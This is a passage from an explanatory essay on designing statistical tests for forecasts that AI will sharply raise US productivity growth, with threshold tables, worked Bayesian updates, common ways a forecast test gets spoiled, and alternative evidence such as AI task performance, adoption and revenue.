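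| Threshold | False alarm in a normal year | Miss if trend growth is 5.4% | Miss if trend growth is 15.4% | Warning, doubling every year | Warning, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 16% | 10% | 0% | 3.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 5% | 2% | 39% | 0% | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% | None | 0.5 years |

Nordhaus's threshold of 20% almost never gives a false alarm, but it would miss an economy growing at 15%, and it gives no warning if growth accelerates quickly. Few people would need a statistical test to notice growth above 10%. A threshold of 3.5% leaves time to respond, but growth has about a 40% chance of crossing it at least once in three normal years.

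The most useful thresholds for an early warning are therefore between 3.5% and 5%, and requiring two years of growth above the lower one can make it more reliable. Two consecutive years above 3.5% would happen by chance only about 2.5% of the time, roughly as often as one year above 5%. The two-year test takes an extra year, but it misses a trend of 5.4% only about 20% of the time, compared with 39% for the one-year test at 5%.

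The false alarm rates are probably underestimates, because years of high growth tend to cluster. The late 1990s would have met the two-year rule without AI. Growth also passed 5% in 2021 as the economy recovered from the pandemic, so a test should exclude recoveries from recessions.

### Published lists with stated failure conditions

Few lists of AI's economic signs specify what result would count as a failure. An exception is *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) by Xupeng Chen, an engineering researcher at New York University. It lists eleven predictions, each with an indicator, a data source and a condition that would refute it. Chen is testing a different claim from those above, that rapid AI adoption could cause an economic crisis by cutting workers' incomes and spending, but the format would suit a growth test equally well.

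The first prediction shows how hard it is to write good conditions. It is that unemployment will rise or wages will stagnate in white-collar jobs exposed to AI, and it fails if exposed occupations have faster wage growth or lower unemployment than comparable ones through 2028. But in Chen's data, wages were already growing more slowly in exposed occupations between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI. If that trend continues, the prediction will seem to succeed. White-collar workers also usually have lower unemployment than others, so unless the comparison group has similar workers, the prediction could fail for a reason unrelated to AI. Both conditions should be based on how much the difference between exposed and comparison occupations changes from its earlier level.

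Chen also predicts that AI will improve so quickly that it displaces workers faster than new tasks absorb them. The prediction fails if benchmark scores level off or if fewer than 20% of businesses deploy AI through 2028. These conditions test two separate claims, so if AI kept improving but too few businesses deployed it, the prediction would fail even though it was right about the technology.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) states conditions for a growth explosion in AI capability itself. It uses the elasticity

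$$p = \frac{d\log \dot{I}}{d\log I}$$

where $I$ is capability and $\dot{I}$ is the rate at which it improves. If a 1% increase in capability speeds up improvement by more than 1%, $p$ is above one and growth accelerates. The paper divides the data into periods wherever the relationship seems to change. Establishing a singularity takes only one period with $p$ above one and no binding physical limit, such as memory or power. Excluding it requires $p$ to be one or less in every period. These rules suit the subject, because one slow period is weak evidence about the next. But for the same reason, data can exclude a singularity only in the periods they cover.

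AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists signs to watch for on three disputed questions but gives no numbers or dates. For whether AI can do hard tasks, the sign is that wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain. For barriers to adoption, it is that AI use spreads into regulated fields such as health care. For research, it is that discoveries start to increase with computing power instead of the number of researchers. These are good measures, but without numbers and dates, two people could look at the same wage data in 2028 and both claim to be right.

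According to the article, the skeptics are ahead so far, but "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The quoted claim is too strong, because long delays weaken the evidence but don't eliminate it.

### A complete test

The test below is for the claim in the first example. Someone who holds it at the end of 2026 could write down these rules:

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 2030, AI can do most cognitive work in the United States, measured by pay, as cheaply and reliably as people. Starting confidence is 30%. |
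| Main series | Labor productivity in nonfarm business |
| Duration | Average annual growth from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the fourth quarter of 2028 |
| Threshold | 4.5% or more is a break, 3.5% to 4.5% is a partial acceleration, and less than 3.5% is ordinary growth |
| Rival explanations | TFP growth must average at least 2.2% in 2027 and 2028. Otherwise a break counts only as a partial acceleration. |
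| Recession | If GDP falls in two consecutive quarters during the test, there is no result and confidence stays at 30%. |
| Revisions | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures as they stand at the end of December 2029 settle the result. Later revisions don't change it. |

If annual productivity growth normally averages 2.1% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a two-year average exceeds 4.5% about 1% of the time and 3.5% about 9% of the time. A repeat of the computer boom, with growth of roughly 3% a year, would usually count as ordinary growth.

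The TFP condition is meant to rule out data center construction and weak hiring as explanations for fast growth. Growth of 4.5% would be 2.4 points above normal, and the condition requires TFP to account for at least half of that excess. TFP would therefore have to grow at least 2.2%, which is 1.2 points above its recent rate of 1.0%. A temporary surge in demand could still meet the condition, so a careful forecaster would also check the San Francisco Fed's adjusted TFP series.

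The forecaster then promises an update for each result:

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 10% | 1% | 81% |
| Partial acceleration | 15% | 9% | 42% |
| Ordinary growth | 75% | 90% | 26% |

The 10% comes from the calculation about delays. The 15% allows for weaker AI systems that help somewhat before 2030. With a middle category, growth of 4.4% no longer counts the same as growth of 1%.

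None of the results would confirm or refute the claim by the 90% and 5% standards, but the same rules could refute a claim about growth itself. Suppose someone predicted that productivity would grow 10% in 2029 after a gradual acceleration. If that claim were true, ordinary growth in 2027 and 2028 might have only a 5% probability. Seeing ordinary growth in those years would then lower confidence in the claim from 30% to about 2%.

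Two people who disagree can use the same rules with different probabilities. An economist who expects capable AI to have little effect on growth might put the chance of a break at 2% even if the claim is true. If a break happened, the economist would have to reconsider that view as well as the forecast about AI.

### How forecasters spoil a test

Extending the deadline after a near miss makes a false confirmation more likely. In a normal economy, the chance that average growth over 2027–28 exceeds 3.5% is 9%. If 2028–29 and 2029–30 also count, the chance that at least one of the three two-year averages exceeds 3.5% is more than 20%.

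Choosing the most striking of twelve independent series after seeing the data also raises the false alarm rate. If each series has a false alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is about 11%. Suppose the chance of finding a strong signal in at least one series is 20% if the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is then less than 2, so the result should raise confidence from 30% to about 43%, not to 81%.

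Treating a miss as a delay is harder to recognize, because part of the adjustment is correct. Suppose a forecaster divides the chances of a growth break like this:

| Date of the break | Forecast at the end of 2026 | Forecast after no break by the end of 2028 | Same forecast moved back two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029–30 | 25% | 42% | 40% |
| After 2030 | 15% | 25% | 40% |
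| Never | 20% | 33% | 20% |

The third column divides each remaining probability by the 60% chance that there would be no break by then. The chance of a break in 2029–30 rises, but so does the chance that there will never be one. Someone who instead delays the whole forecast by two years keeps the chance of "never" at 20%, which ignores the evidence from those two years about whether AI will transform the economy. Repeating this every two years would make the forecast impossible to refute.

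Skeptics can also spoil a test by raising the threshold after seeing the result. For example, someone might say in 2026 that 5% growth would change their mind, then dismiss 5% growth in 2028 as an investment boom. If an investment boom is a good reason to reject the evidence, the rules should include that exception from the start, as they do the TFP condition.

### More direct evidence about AI

Suppose independent testers gave AI systems a random sample of week-long office jobs at the end of 2028, and the systems completed fewer than half of them acceptably. This result might have a 15% chance of occurring if AI will be able to do most cognitive work by 2030, and a 60% chance if it won't. Confidence that AI will reach that level by 2030 would then fall from 30% to about 10%, a much larger drop than two years of ordinary economic growth would cause.

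The jobs need to resemble real work. Chen notes that controlled experiments found that AI sped up single tasks by 14% to 56%, while a field study found that experienced programmers were slower with AI tools in their normal work. The field study dates from 2025 and the tools have improved since, but people still need time to check the AI's output and fit it into a larger project, and a short test can leave that time out.

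Adoption data can show an effect before growth data do. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect workers to use generative AI for 8% of working hours in 2030 if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid, up from about 3% in 2024. Their median growth forecasts for the same two cases are 2.0% and 3.3%, a difference that one good or bad year could hide. By these forecasts, the share of working hours spent using AI is a better measure than growth for telling slow progress from rapid progress. The data have to measure how much people use AI, since a firm that uses it once a week can count as an adopter in a survey. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now publishes indicators of adoption and the labor market alongside its growth series.

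AI revenue shows whether customers find the technology worth paying for. If AI companies' sales to American customers tripled from $50 billion to $150 billion in a year, the increase would be obvious in their accounts, although it would be only about 0.3% of GDP. But some of the revenue may come from other AI companies spending investors' money, and falling prices can keep revenue low while use grows quickly. The most informative revenue comes from established businesses that keep renewing their contracts.

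| Evidence | Best for testing whether | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | AI can do the work | Test tasks may be easier than real jobs |
| Adoption | People use it for much of their work | Surveys may count very light use |
| AI revenue | Customers value it | Prices fall, and AI companies buy from each other |
| Productivity and GDP | It has changed the whole economy | The effect may come late, and other causes are common |

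Direct evidence of what AI can do also helps with interpreting growth. Suppose a forecaster is 50% confident in the view that AI able to do most cognitive work would have a 60% chance of pushing growth above 10% within two years. If that view is wrong, the forecaster expects no such growth. If tests show in 2030 that AI can do the work, and growth is still below 10% at the end of 2032, confidence in the view should fall from 50% to 29%. If the tests show that AI still can't do the work, both views predict ordinary growth, so confidence should stay at 50%.
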